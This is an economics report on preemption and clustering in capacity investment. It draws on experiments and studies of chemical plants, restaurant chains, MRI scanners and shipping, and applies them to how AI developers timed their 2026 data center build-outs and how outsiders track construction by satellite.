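The stakes in these experiments were small. A point in Anderson and colleagues' three-player rounds was worth 15 cents, and students earned $19.56 on average. The software also prevented students from investing below their cost, so nobody could lose money by acting too soon. A developer that builds too early can lose billions, which may make it more patient than the students. Oprea and colleagues found that players behaved much the same whether the game was presented in terms of gains or losses, but that is a much smaller change than raising the stakes from a few dollars to the price of a data center.

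The subjects also decided alone, often within seconds. A developer's board has months and can hire people to work out the best response, so it may avoid the simplest mistakes but may also react more slowly. We therefore can't infer from a two-second gap between sales in a laboratory whether rival developers would respond within a month or a year.

None of the main experiments included build time. An investment or sale took effect immediately, so a player couldn't start a project, notice a rival and then stop. Yet early detection could save a developer the most money in that situation.

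The main experiments changed the groups between rounds, partly so that players couldn't build up an understanding with a particular rival. Brunnermeier and Morgan looked for signs of collusion and found none. But AI developers face the same few rivals for years, so they may find it easier to hold back together.

Kassab and Xie (2025) ran an experiment on patent races that more closely resembles repeated building, since paired players invest round after round and know who is ahead. Players invested most when they were tied, less when they led and least when they were behind. Seeing a rival's progress may therefore discourage a developer that is far behind, while two developers that see they are level may both spend more. But the players were racing toward a fixed target, and AI developers have no agreed endpoint.

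## Studies of timing in other industries

Companies that build chemical plants, order ships or open restaurants have far more at stake than the students in those experiments. But economists can't control what these companies know about each other. The records show when a company invested but rarely why, and the same dates often fit several explanations.

### Chemical plants

A chemical plant is expensive, takes a long time to build and adds a large block of capacity at once. In the early 1970s DuPont had 40 percent of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and began building a plant twice the normal size to stop its rivals from expanding.

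Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, studied 24 chemical products to test whether firms gain from preemptive expansion. When one firm added capacity, its rivals became less likely to expand, but the effect was temporary and the firm gained no lasting market share. Large firms tended to maintain their share, while smaller ones tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. They conclude that preemption mainly helps firms take turns building, so that they don't all expand at once and end up with too much capacity.

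The temporary effect fits the two-firm race, in which the follower waits almost three years and then invests anyway. If AI developers behave the same way, a rival's visible site may delay a developer's next project without reducing how much it eventually builds. The bunching among small firms is harder to interpret, because preemption can make similar firms invest at about the same time, but so can a rise in demand that affects them all.

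Firms may also bunch their expansions by mistake. In *Learning to time capacity expansions*, Henderson and Cool (2003) followed 72 petrochemical companies in the United States, Europe and Japan from 1975 to 1995 and found that they got better at timing, mainly after poor results of their own rather than by watching others. The improvement was much clearer for plants on new sites than for additions to existing ones. If firms had to learn from bad results, some of their earlier timing was probably wrong, whereas firms in the preemption models make no such mistakes. AI developers have built very large sites for only a few years, mostly while compute was scarce, so they have had little chance to learn in this way.

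*Resolving the Commitment versus Flexibility Trade-off* examines how build time affects investment in the same industry, petrochemicals, over the same period. The study exists in two versions with slightly different results. In one, firms invest more as build time lengthens, up to a point, and then less. In the other, longer build times increase investment, and the effect weakens only when build times are extremely long. Both versions conclude that competition may be fiercer where firms build slowly, and that uncertainty doesn't always discourage investment. A likely reason is that a firm that waits until demand is clear will open its plant too late to profit from it. In the models covered earlier, a build time that all firms share makes little difference, so these results suggest that the models leave out something important.

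### When one firm's purchase speeds up another's

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite three older studies that found a firm becomes more likely to adopt a new technology once a rival has adopted it. Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), who studied computer-controlled machine tools, attribute this to an epidemic effect, in which a technology spreads from user to user. Hannan and McDowell (1987) attribute it to spillovers between banks that installed cash machines. Levin, Levin and Meisel (1992), who studied optical scanners in grocery stores, argue that information reached other stores through customers.

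Preemption could produce the same pattern even if no firm learns from the first investor that the technology is profitable. In the earlier five-firm example without a cluster, no firm invests for more than eight years, and then all five invest within eight months. A statistician would find that a firm's chance of investing in any given month rises sharply after the first investment, but the falling price and the race for places cause that rise.

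Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that these studies used yearly data, which makes it hard to tell a true cluster from investments made a few months apart. As an example of more precise dating, they mention Kaniovski and Peneder (2008), which uses social security records to date a firm's entry to the day it hired its first employee. But even with exact dates, we couldn't tell whether a firm moved because it learned from a rival, feared losing its place or saw the same drop in price as its rival did.

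### Hamburger restaurants in Canada

Igami and Yang (2016), in *Unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic games*, tried to separate preemption from other motives by estimating what restaurant chains would have done without preemption. They used old telephone directories to find when and where five hamburger chains opened and closed restaurants between 1970 and 2005. Their data cover 400 small markets in seven Canadian cities, where each market is a group of restaurants within about half a mile of each other. Managers who planned new restaurants told them that three restaurants were usually enough to saturate such a market.

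Once Igami and Yang allowed for lasting differences between these markets, they found that chains were less likely to open a restaurant where rivals already had one. A simple comparison of the markets misleadingly suggests that chains were slightly more likely to open there. Good locations attract every chain, which can hide the fact that each rival makes a location less profitable. Igami and Yang note that Toivanen and Waterson's 2005 study of McDonald's and Burger King in Britain found a positive effect of rivals without allowing for such differences. The same problem would arise in a study of AI data centers. Two developers may build in the same region because it has cheap land and spare electricity, even if each would prefer to have the region to itself.

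Igami and Yang then estimated a full model in three steps. They sorted the markets into three types by how the number of restaurants changed over time. For each type, they estimated how likely a chain was to open or close a restaurant, given how many it and its rivals already had. Finally, they looked for the profits and opening costs that would make the chains' actual behavior more profitable than a thousand slightly different strategies.

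A new McDonald's reduced the profit of the chain's other restaurants in the same market about 1.5 times as much as a rival's restaurant did. For the other four chains, it was about eight times as much. A chain therefore had a reason not to expand even when expanding could keep a rival out. If a chain's own restaurants had competed with each other only as much as with a rival's, McDonald's would have reached an average of half a restaurant per market by 1984, five years earlier than in the main model. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off if a new data center lowers the rent or revenue from its existing ones.

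To measure preemption, Igami and Yang simulated what would happen if McDonald's rivals opened and closed restaurants without regard to what McDonald's did. McDonald's still faced about as much competition, but it could no longer deter rivals. In the simulation, it did not reach an average of one restaurant for every four markets until 1992, more than ten years later than in the main model.

That effect is very large, but it depends on how a world without preemption is defined. When Igami and Yang removed the rivals altogether, McDonald's expanded faster than in the first simulation because it had more customers to itself. The model also holds each market's underlying appeal constant for 35 years, and it may have other equilibria with different dates.

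In another simulation, every chain fixed its plans at the start and couldn't react to its rivals. The chains opened unusually many restaurants in the first few years and almost none afterward. Fixed dates had the opposite effect in the earlier example with hidden investment, where they removed the race and delayed the first investment. One likely reason is that the price of investing keeps falling in that example, so firms gain by waiting, whereas the cost of opening a restaurant in Igami and Yang's model doesn't fall. So when hardware prices are flat or rising, hiding investments from rivals may do little to delay investment.

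The industry also fits a different explanation, in which chains learn from each other. Yang (2011), in *An Empirical Model of Industry Dynamics with Common Uncertainty and Learning*, studied Canadian hamburger chains this way. In that account, a chain that opens in an untested market shows the others that the market may be profitable. The two explanations are compatible, since a chain could learn from rivals in some markets and try to keep them out of others.

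### How much of the effect of competition is preemption

Competition can change when a firm invests, even without preemption. A firm that expects to lose customers to a rival has less to gain from investing, so it waits for a lower price. Economists call this loss of customers business stealing. In the two-firm example, preemption brings the first investment forward and business stealing delays the second.

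Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, estimated how business stealing and preemption affected when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. He inferred the hospitals' profits and costs by comparing hospitals that bought at different times and faced different demand and competition. Competition changed the purchase dates substantially, mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted for a small but statistically significant share of the change.

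Hospitals may have had other reasons to hurry. *Hospital adoption of medical technology* (Teplensky, Pauly and colleagues, 1995) compares three motives for buying MRI scanners: profit, better care and a wish to be at the forefront of technology. It links purchases to the wish to be at the forefront. A hospital that buys early for prestige can look as if it is trying to preempt its neighbors, and an AI developer that wants to own the world's largest data center can look as if it is trying to preempt its rivals.

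Researchers can also look for preemption by comparing markets of different sizes. In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues studied American drive-in movie theaters between 1945 and 1957. A very small town had room for only one theater whatever its owner did, and several would open in a large city anyway, so an early theater could keep out a rival only in a town of intermediate size. If owners were trying to preempt each other, early openings should be especially common in those towns. General optimism about drive-ins would not obviously produce this pattern.

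*Risky Preemptive Investment* (Fang and Yang, 2024) finds that when a chain invests in an establishment to preempt rivals, it increases the risk that the establishment will eventually close.

### Shipowners who underestimate their rivals

In all of these accounts of preemption, firms invest early because they expect their rivals to respond. Shipowners seem to fail to anticipate how their rivals will respond. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal and grain. When ships earn a lot, used ships become expensive and owners order many new ones, but investors who buy at such times tend to earn low returns.

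Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors by shipowners. Owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their rivals will order in response, an error often called competition neglect. Greenwood and Hanson estimate that even modest errors can cause large swings in prices and investment.

An example with invented numbers shows how competition neglect works. Suppose demand has risen and every ship now earns $20 million a year. An owner needs $10 million a year to cover the cost of a new ship, and each new ship reduces every ship's annual earnings by $0.5 million. Many small owners keep ordering ships until they expect a new one to earn exactly $10 million a year.

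| Share of new orders that owners foresee | New ships ordered | What each ship actually earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 | $10 million |
| 80 percent | 25 | $7.5 million |
| 50 percent | 40 | Nothing |

Owners who overlook one new order in five earn a quarter less than they need. If demand also falls back slightly, so that each ship would have earned $18 million with no new orders, the 25 new ships reduce earnings to $5.5 million per ship.

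Build time makes the error easier to make, because earnings stay high while the new ships are being built. Build time also gets longer when many owners order at once. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) models the industry to measure how these delays affect investment and prices.

Firms can also overbuild because they misjudge demand, even if they predict their rivals perfectly. Jeon (2017) describes how container shipping companies ordered many new ships during the trade boom of the mid-2000s. A lot of them arrived after the 2008 financial crisis, when there was too little cargo to fill them, and the companies had to cut prices. Many industry experts blamed poor forecasts of demand, though a single crash is weak evidence of bad judgment, since few people foresaw the crisis.

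### Telling a race from a mistake

Preemption and competition neglect can both lead several firms to build too early. A firm that preempts its rivals expects them to respond and wants to act first, while one that neglects them builds because it doesn't expect much of a response.

| | Preemption | Learning from rivals | Competition neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm believes | Rivals will take its place if it waits | Rivals may know something about demand | Rivals will build less than they really will |
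| Where firms hurry most | Where an early firm can keep a rival out or delay it | Where demand is hard to judge | Wherever current earnings are high |
| Returns after a boom | As expected, on average | As expected, on average | Lower than expected |
| Effect of seeing rivals' plans sooner | May start a race | More imitation | Less building, if firms take notice |

The best evidence of competition neglect would come from comparing the rival capacity a firm forecast when it committed its money with what its rivals later built. Researchers rarely get the board papers that contain such forecasts, so they usually have to infer neglect from returns.

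Evidence from returns is less conclusive. A race can eliminate the extra profit from investing early, but firms that predict each other correctly shouldn't regularly earn less than they expected. If low returns repeatedly follow booms, as in shipping, the more natural explanation is that investors made mistakes. But they might instead knowingly accept lower returns in good times, perhaps because the risk seems smaller.

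The last row of the table matters for monitoring. Better information about construction would help a developer that underestimates its rivals, but it could also make a race possible where there was none. Information also may not be enough, because the shipowners who overlook their rivals' orders do so even though brokers publish how many ships are on order.

### How far data centers resemble these industries

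No industry in these studies resembles AI data centers in every respect. MRI scanners, cash machines and store scanners are probably the best comparison for the long fall in the price of computing, since all were new electronic equipment that improved over time. Shipping is a better comparison for the shortage of 2026. Server prices rose with chip rents that year, much as ship prices rise with shipping earnings, and queues for turbines and grid connections grew, as shipyard delays do in a boom.

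Petrochemical plants are the closest match to AI data centers in build time and visibility, because they are large, fixed sites that rivals can watch for months or years before they open. A hamburger restaurant is also easy to see, but it opens sooner and costs much less. The restaurant study is a closer match in the number of rivals, with five chains and room for about three restaurants in each market. Bulk shipping has many small owners, so a single order hardly affects the others, whereas one gigawatt site can change the balance between two AI developers.

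Some of the differences make a race more likely in AI. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* models an industry with a few firms and finds that preemption races are more common when firms sell similar products, can recover much of their investment, and use equipment that wears out quickly. Rented compute meets all three conditions fairly well, because customers can switch between suppliers, owners can move or rent out chips, and companies depreciate servers over only five or six years.

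The comparison is weakest when a developer uses a data center to train its own models. A new ship or chemical plant mostly adds capacity to an existing market. A developer with more compute may train a better model and take customers from all its rivals at once, and that model may also help build the next one. The restaurant and hospital studies measure competition for a limited number of local customers, so their estimates of preemption could be much too low for AI. They could also be too high if rivals catch up within a few months, because an early data center would then not keep them out for long.

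## How AI developers have timed their build-outs

Economists who studied those industries usually knew when companies built but not why. AI executives explain their purchases in public, but they have investors to persuade, so their contracts are better evidence of their plans than their speeches. Anthropic described many of its compute contracts in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its planned sale of shares.

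### The risk of buying too much

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses" might arrive within a year or two. In the interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute.

Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company already had to decide how much compute it wanted at the end of 2027. If growth continued, revenue would by then be running at $1 trillion a year. But if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total, and revenue came to $800 billion a year instead, Amodei said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

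*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) highlights two other mistakes Amodei described. Growth might be fivefold instead of tenfold, or it might come a year late. Both sound milder than the $800 billion case but would be far worse.

| What happens to revenue | Yearly rate at the end of 2027 | Share of the $1 trillion bill it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | 100 percent |
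| Falls a fifth short | $800 billion | 80 percent |
| Grows fivefold each year | $250 billion | 25 percent |
| Grows tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | 10 percent |

A small error in the forecast growth rate compounds for as long as the data center takes to build, while the cost of the data center stays the same. A developer that could get compute in three months would only have to predict whether revenue would rise by 80 percent in that time.

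Amodei therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. He accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away, and that it might still have bought too much. Patel objected that the extra compute would be worth having if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei conceded some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. If it did, its creditors would sell or rent out its data centers, probably cheaply, and a developer that had held back might be able to take them over.

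He illustrated the choice with a simplified example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half of the compute to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models. The middle row of the next table is his example, and we calculated the other two rows from the same ratio.

| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
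| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

In this model, a developer that buys too little compute makes a lot of money but has little compute left for research. Amodei said that demand, not the company, determines how compute is split between serving customers and research.

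In the first half of 2026, Anthropic evidently kept compute for research even though its customers wanted more than it could supply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in that period went on serving paying customers, while at least 66 percent went on training, research and internal use.

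### What happened to Anthropic's forecast

Within three months the forecast proved too low. "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," Amodei told a conference in May, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*. Revenue and usage had instead grown at an annualized rate of 80x in the first quarter. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the growth "too hard to handle".

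An annualized rate makes the error look larger than it was. Tenfold growth in a year means multiplying by about 1.8 each quarter, and 80-fold growth by about 3. Anthropic therefore ended the quarter with roughly 1.7 times the demand it had planned for. The extra demand caused slowdowns at busy hours, and subscribers hit their usage limits sooner than before, according to Clubic's *Ça nous a surpris*.

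Growth then slowed. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The last increase was 45 percent, a rate that would multiply revenue a little more than fourfold in a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when rivals' models compared well with Anthropic's. A developer can therefore misjudge its own sales even if it predicts the whole market correctly.

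Anthropic's revenue was still ahead of the original plan. By the third quarter it was running at about $67 billion a year, whereas growing tenfold over the year from $10 billion in January would have brought it to about $42 billion by mid-August. Amodei's caution lost Anthropic sales in the spring, but a developer that had extrapolated from first-quarter growth would have bought far too much computing capacity.

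### The risk of buying too little

Other executives worry more about falling behind demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon could pay for its plan. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

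Neither of them weighed the two risks against each other in those remarks. Mark Zuckerberg was even vaguer. Meta had just raised its spending plan by $10 billion, but he told analysts in April 2026 that it had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

Amazon can take bigger risks on capacity than Anthropic because it rents computers to many companies. If one AI developer needs less than expected, another customer may take the capacity. But Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

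By the autumn, Anthropic was also making the argument for building more. In its prospectus, it says the supply of compute will be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. According to thezvi, it also says there that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can speed up its own development. If so, a shortage of compute threatens the company's survival as well as its sales.

Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that customers may not be ready in time because many large companies still use AI for basic tasks that older models can handle. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered. Anthropic forecasts revenue of at least $190 billion in 2028. If all five deals were running by then, revenue could come in 46 percent below that figure and still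 cover them, though it would leave nothing for other expenses. That is far more room for error than in the trillion-dollar example, but Anthropic's revenue must still grow by about half from its third-quarter rate to cover the five deals alone.

### How developers keep their options open

Developers can commit to a data center in stages. At Abilene, Crusoe began with two buildings and a little over 200 megawatts in June 2024, according to Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build*. It started the other six buildings in March 2025, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*. The company had nine months to watch demand before it committed to more than four fifths of the capacity.

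A contract can also let a developer back out. The next table shows the terms in an earlier, confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
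| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not reported |

The four firm contracts make up 80 percent of the total, so most of Anthropic's flexibility comes from SpaceXAI. The two companies later enlarged that deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the 90-day notice still applies and Anthropic pays in full during it, leaving would cost about $9 billion. SpaceXAI, itself an AI developer, would then bear the risk of weak demand, because it would have to find another customer for the chips.

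Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary with what they include. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* cites an estimate of $542 to 567 billion, including $125 to 150 billion for capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an estimate of up to $807 billion, which also includes spending that may never happen. An observer who treated the largest figure as a building plan would overestimate how much compute Anthropic has committed to buy.

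Meta uses leases to postpone payment. According to Fitzgerald, it will pay 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Texas and Louisiana, with investors paying the rest, and will start renting the finished sites in 2028 and 2029. A lease also makes a developer dependent on someone else's schedule. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

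In principle, developers can decide on chips later than on the rest of a data center. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, close to the two-thirds share in Epoch AI's cost model. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it assumes they went into service one quarter after their sale. But Google seems to be buying far ahead. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, although those commitments cover more than chips.

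### The pause in Wisconsin

Microsoft used this flexibility at its Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where it broke ground in January 2024. A year later it paused work on two areas meant for later phases, of 115 and 791 acres, but kept building on the first 215 acres, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*.

When Microsoft paused work at its Mount Pleasant site, it said it was evaluating the project's scope and "recent changes in technology", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* (2025). Work resumed but had stopped again by March 2025. Microsoft did not explain the new pause to the station, saying only that the first phase was on schedule.

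That September, Microsoft committed another $4 billion to a second data center of similar size in *Made in Wisconsin*. Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* says the builder planned to start the second phase on November 1, 2025. *Mount Pleasant*, a page of notes on the site, gives 2027 as the opening year and says Microsoft has approval for 15 more buildings.

The pause is consistent with the argument for waiting when technology is improving quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reaching buyers in early 2025, and a hall designed for older chips might not have suited them. Microsoft could wait at little cost because it already owned the land and had done only preliminary work on it.

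Microsoft's statement is also consistent with doubts about demand. A rival watching from above would have seen the machines stop but not why. A rival that concluded Microsoft was slowing down everywhere would have been wrong, because in October 2025, before the second phase restarted, the company's Atlanta site became the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. We can't tell whether the delay helped Microsoft. It may have got a better building, but it was short of capacity in 2026.

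### When the largest sites started

The next table gives the start dates of five of the largest American sites. The compute figures are from Epoch AI for late November 2026, except for Fairwater, whose figure is from May.

| Site | Developers using it | Construction start | Compute, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI | January 2024 | 450,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | February 2024 | 818,000 |
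| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | June 2024 (land clearing from late May) | 1,019,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | February 2025 | 1,475,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Early 2025 (conversion to AI) | 770,000 |

Three sites started within about five months of each other in 2024, and the other two started at about the same time in early 2025. Random dates often cluster like this. If five developers each picked a date at random within an 18-month period, there would be an 81 percent chance that at least three of the dates fell within five months of each other.

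The pattern also depends on what counts as a start. Prometheus would drop out of the 2025 group if we dated its start to 2017, when Meta began the original data center. Counting phases separately would add the second phase at Abilene to that group.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would each reach a gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 reached it in the first half of 2026, although their construction had started a year apart. Abilene reached it in about November, when Prometheus and the Atlanta site were probably still short of a gigawatt. Delays to some projects can easily spread out dates that were forecast to fall close together, so an observer should record forecast and actual dates separately.

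The lead also changed hands often. Colossus 1 was the largest site by compute for almost ten months, until June 2025. The lead then changed five more times by the end of May 2026, and nobody held it for longer than four months. A site that takes 16 months to open therefore keeps the lead for only a short time. However, a developer's total compute matters more than its largest site, and may give it a longer lead.

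### Capital spending

Spending figures cover whole companies and come out every quarter. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. After reporting first-quarter results in April 2026, they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year. The table shows Fitzgerald's later figures. The growth rate for Microsoft comes from the Israeli news site Ynet.

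| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118 percent | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114 percent | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About +30 percent | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80 percent | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
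| Total | $210 billion | +84 percent | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

All four raised their spending plans between January and July. They had done the same in autumn 2025, when their combined forecast for that year passed $380 billion, according to CNBC figures relayed by the Greek news site Reporter. In October 2026, Meta raised the bottom of its range, Microsoft cut its plan, and the other two made no change. Early statements suggested that spending would rise in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks it will probably total a trillion dollars.

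The companies publish results on the same few days, so their announcements cluster even if they made their decisions at different times. In April 2026 all four reported within two minutes of each other, and Google and Meta each raised their spending plans by $10 billion. Neither could have been reacting to the other's announcement that day, though both had seen the previous quarter's figures.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of build-outs. Amazon's spending includes warehouses, and spending rises when components get more expensive, which Meta cited as one reason for its April increase.

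### Five explanations for building together

If developers are trying to preempt each other, they should hurry most when a rival could take something they can't get later, and hurry less when a rival drops out. Amodei told Patel that he expects the AI industry to have room for "three, maybe four" companies, as in cloud computing. At least five were building at the largest scale in 2026. In the earlier example, the belief that there were more contenders than places was enough to bring investment forward by years.

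Developers' actions provide weaker evidence. Anthropic declined to match a hypothetical rival's trillion dollars because it feared bankruptcy, a danger the theory leaves out. When OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, Microsoft took the capacity. That looks more like a shortage of capacity than a race, because in a race OpenAI's withdrawal could have let the remaining developers ease off a little. But Microsoft may also have wanted to keep the site from another rival.

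Shared prices and new chip generations should affect all buyers, including those that don't compete in AI, and should affect chip orders more than land clearing, which happens a year or more earlier. Higher prices can explain only a small part of the 2026 increase in the four companies' planned spending. If servers cost 15 percent more, a whole data center costs about 10 percent more, but planned spending rose by more than 75 percent.

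Google and Amazon make extensive use of their own chips, while Microsoft and Meta mainly buy from Nvidia. Comparing the two pairs helps separate the effect of Nvidia's release schedule from other causes. If Nvidia's new products determine when developers spend, spending should rise most at Microsoft and Meta, but in the third quarter it rose most at Google and Amazon. The comparison covers only four companies, so one late delivery at Microsoft could have produced this difference.

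If developers learn from rivals, they should expand their plans some time after a well-informed rival signals strong demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who knew his company's sales, announced very strong demand in May 2026, and Amazon and Google both announced larger plans in July. But both also supply Anthropic, and their new contracts with it began in April and May, so they may have been building what Anthropic had ordered.

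Data center investments may cluster because several owners are building for the same developer, a cause that the usual explanations leave out. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of sites owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack, and OpenAI as a user of sites owned by Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42. When Anthropic underestimated its growth, it turned to several suppliers within months. Counting those suppliers' projects as separate decisions would make one developer's correction look like a cluster of independent investments.

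If cheap capital drove the timing of build-outs, companies would build when money is easy to raise and stop when it isn't, and those that depend on outside investors should react most. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But Anthropic's debt was not especially cheap, since its junior bonds yielded about 8.5 percent.

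The four large companies had $62 billion of free cash flow in the year to September, 70 percent less than a year earlier, and three of them had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Google's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its results, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent. If cheap capital was driving the build-out, these companies should cut their plans for 2027. If they don't, they probably have other reasons to build.

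Finally, shared queues for power and equipment can make projects open at the same time even if nobody intended it. If this is happening, start and opening dates should follow grid approvals and equipment deliveries, and developers in the same region should be late at the same time. SynMax found that developers had once given 2026 as the opening date for nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 gigawatts, but that only about 200, totaling around 10 gigawatts, were likely to open that year. If most of the others open in 2027 and 2028, they will look like a new wave of investment, even though their developers had planned to open them in 2026.

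Regulators could also cause developers to build at the same time. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. If several operators change their rules at once, many waiting projects may start within months of each other.

The queues and the shared customers are the explanations with the most direct evidence, because companies have cited late deliveries and have signed contracts with known dates. They explain the timing of openings and orders better than they explain why so many developers want so much compute at once. Preemption may explain part of that, but strong demand that every developer can see would too.

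### How to test for clustering

A statistical test would first have to show that start dates are closer together than they would be by chance. A researcher could shift each developer's list of start dates by a random number of months, count how often rivals' starts fall within three months of each other, and repeat this thousands of times to estimate how often that happens by coincidence. The researcher would need to adjust for growth before doing this, because every developer builds more each year and the later years would otherwise look like one large cluster.

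Five sites are far too few for such a test. Even if 40 starts were spread randomly over two years, there would be a 16 percent chance that some month had six or more. A month with seven would be stronger evidence, since the chance of seven or more is about 4 percent.

A researcher would also need to choose the sites carefully. Epoch AI's database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 percent). It prioritizes large sites, mostly ones that opened in 2024 or later, and includes unfinished projects only if they are likely to be completed. These rules leave out older and abandoned projects and can make starts look more concentrated than they were. Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft sites near Prometheus while looking for Prometheus, so neighboring sites are more likely to be listed. The researcher should therefore select sites by a fixed rule, such as including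 every large power application in a region, and group them by who uses the chips instead of who owns them.

Evidence that developers start building at around the same time would not show why they do. To investigate the cause, the researcher could compare the date a site started with the date outsiders found out about it. If a developer clears land in January and the press reports the site in June, rivals that learn from the site or race against it can't respond until they know about it, so their projects should follow the June date. If cheaper chips or a new source of credit caused all the projects, the rivals should start around January, whether or not they know about each other. The comparison would be less reliable where developers share suppliers, because a turbine maker or an electric utility may tell one developer about another's plans long before the press reports them.

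## How early outsiders detect a data center under construction

An outsider with no contacts at a turbine maker or a utility has to rely on news reports, public records and overhead images. Epoch AI publishes its method for combining these sources, along with dated notes on individual sites that show when each piece of information became available.

### From a news report to an estimate in megawatts

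Epoch AI usually learns from someone else that a site exists. It lists company announcements, news outlets, other databases, social media posts and its own earlier research as its main leads. For example, the data firm Aterio reported the Goodnight site, and the *New York Times* reported Amazon's data centers in Mississippi.

A report of a new data center may name only its county. To find the Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. If images don't reveal the location, the analysts use AI tools to search for permits and other documents that give an address.

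Once outsiders have the location, they can follow construction on free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. New images arrive about every three days, and each pixel covers ten meters on the ground. That is sharp enough to show cleared land, new buildings and finished roofs, but clouds often block the view. Research cited in *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) found that more frequent passes don't necessarily produce more cloud-free images. An observer gets a usable image every six days on average if half of all passes are clear, but only once a month if one in ten is.

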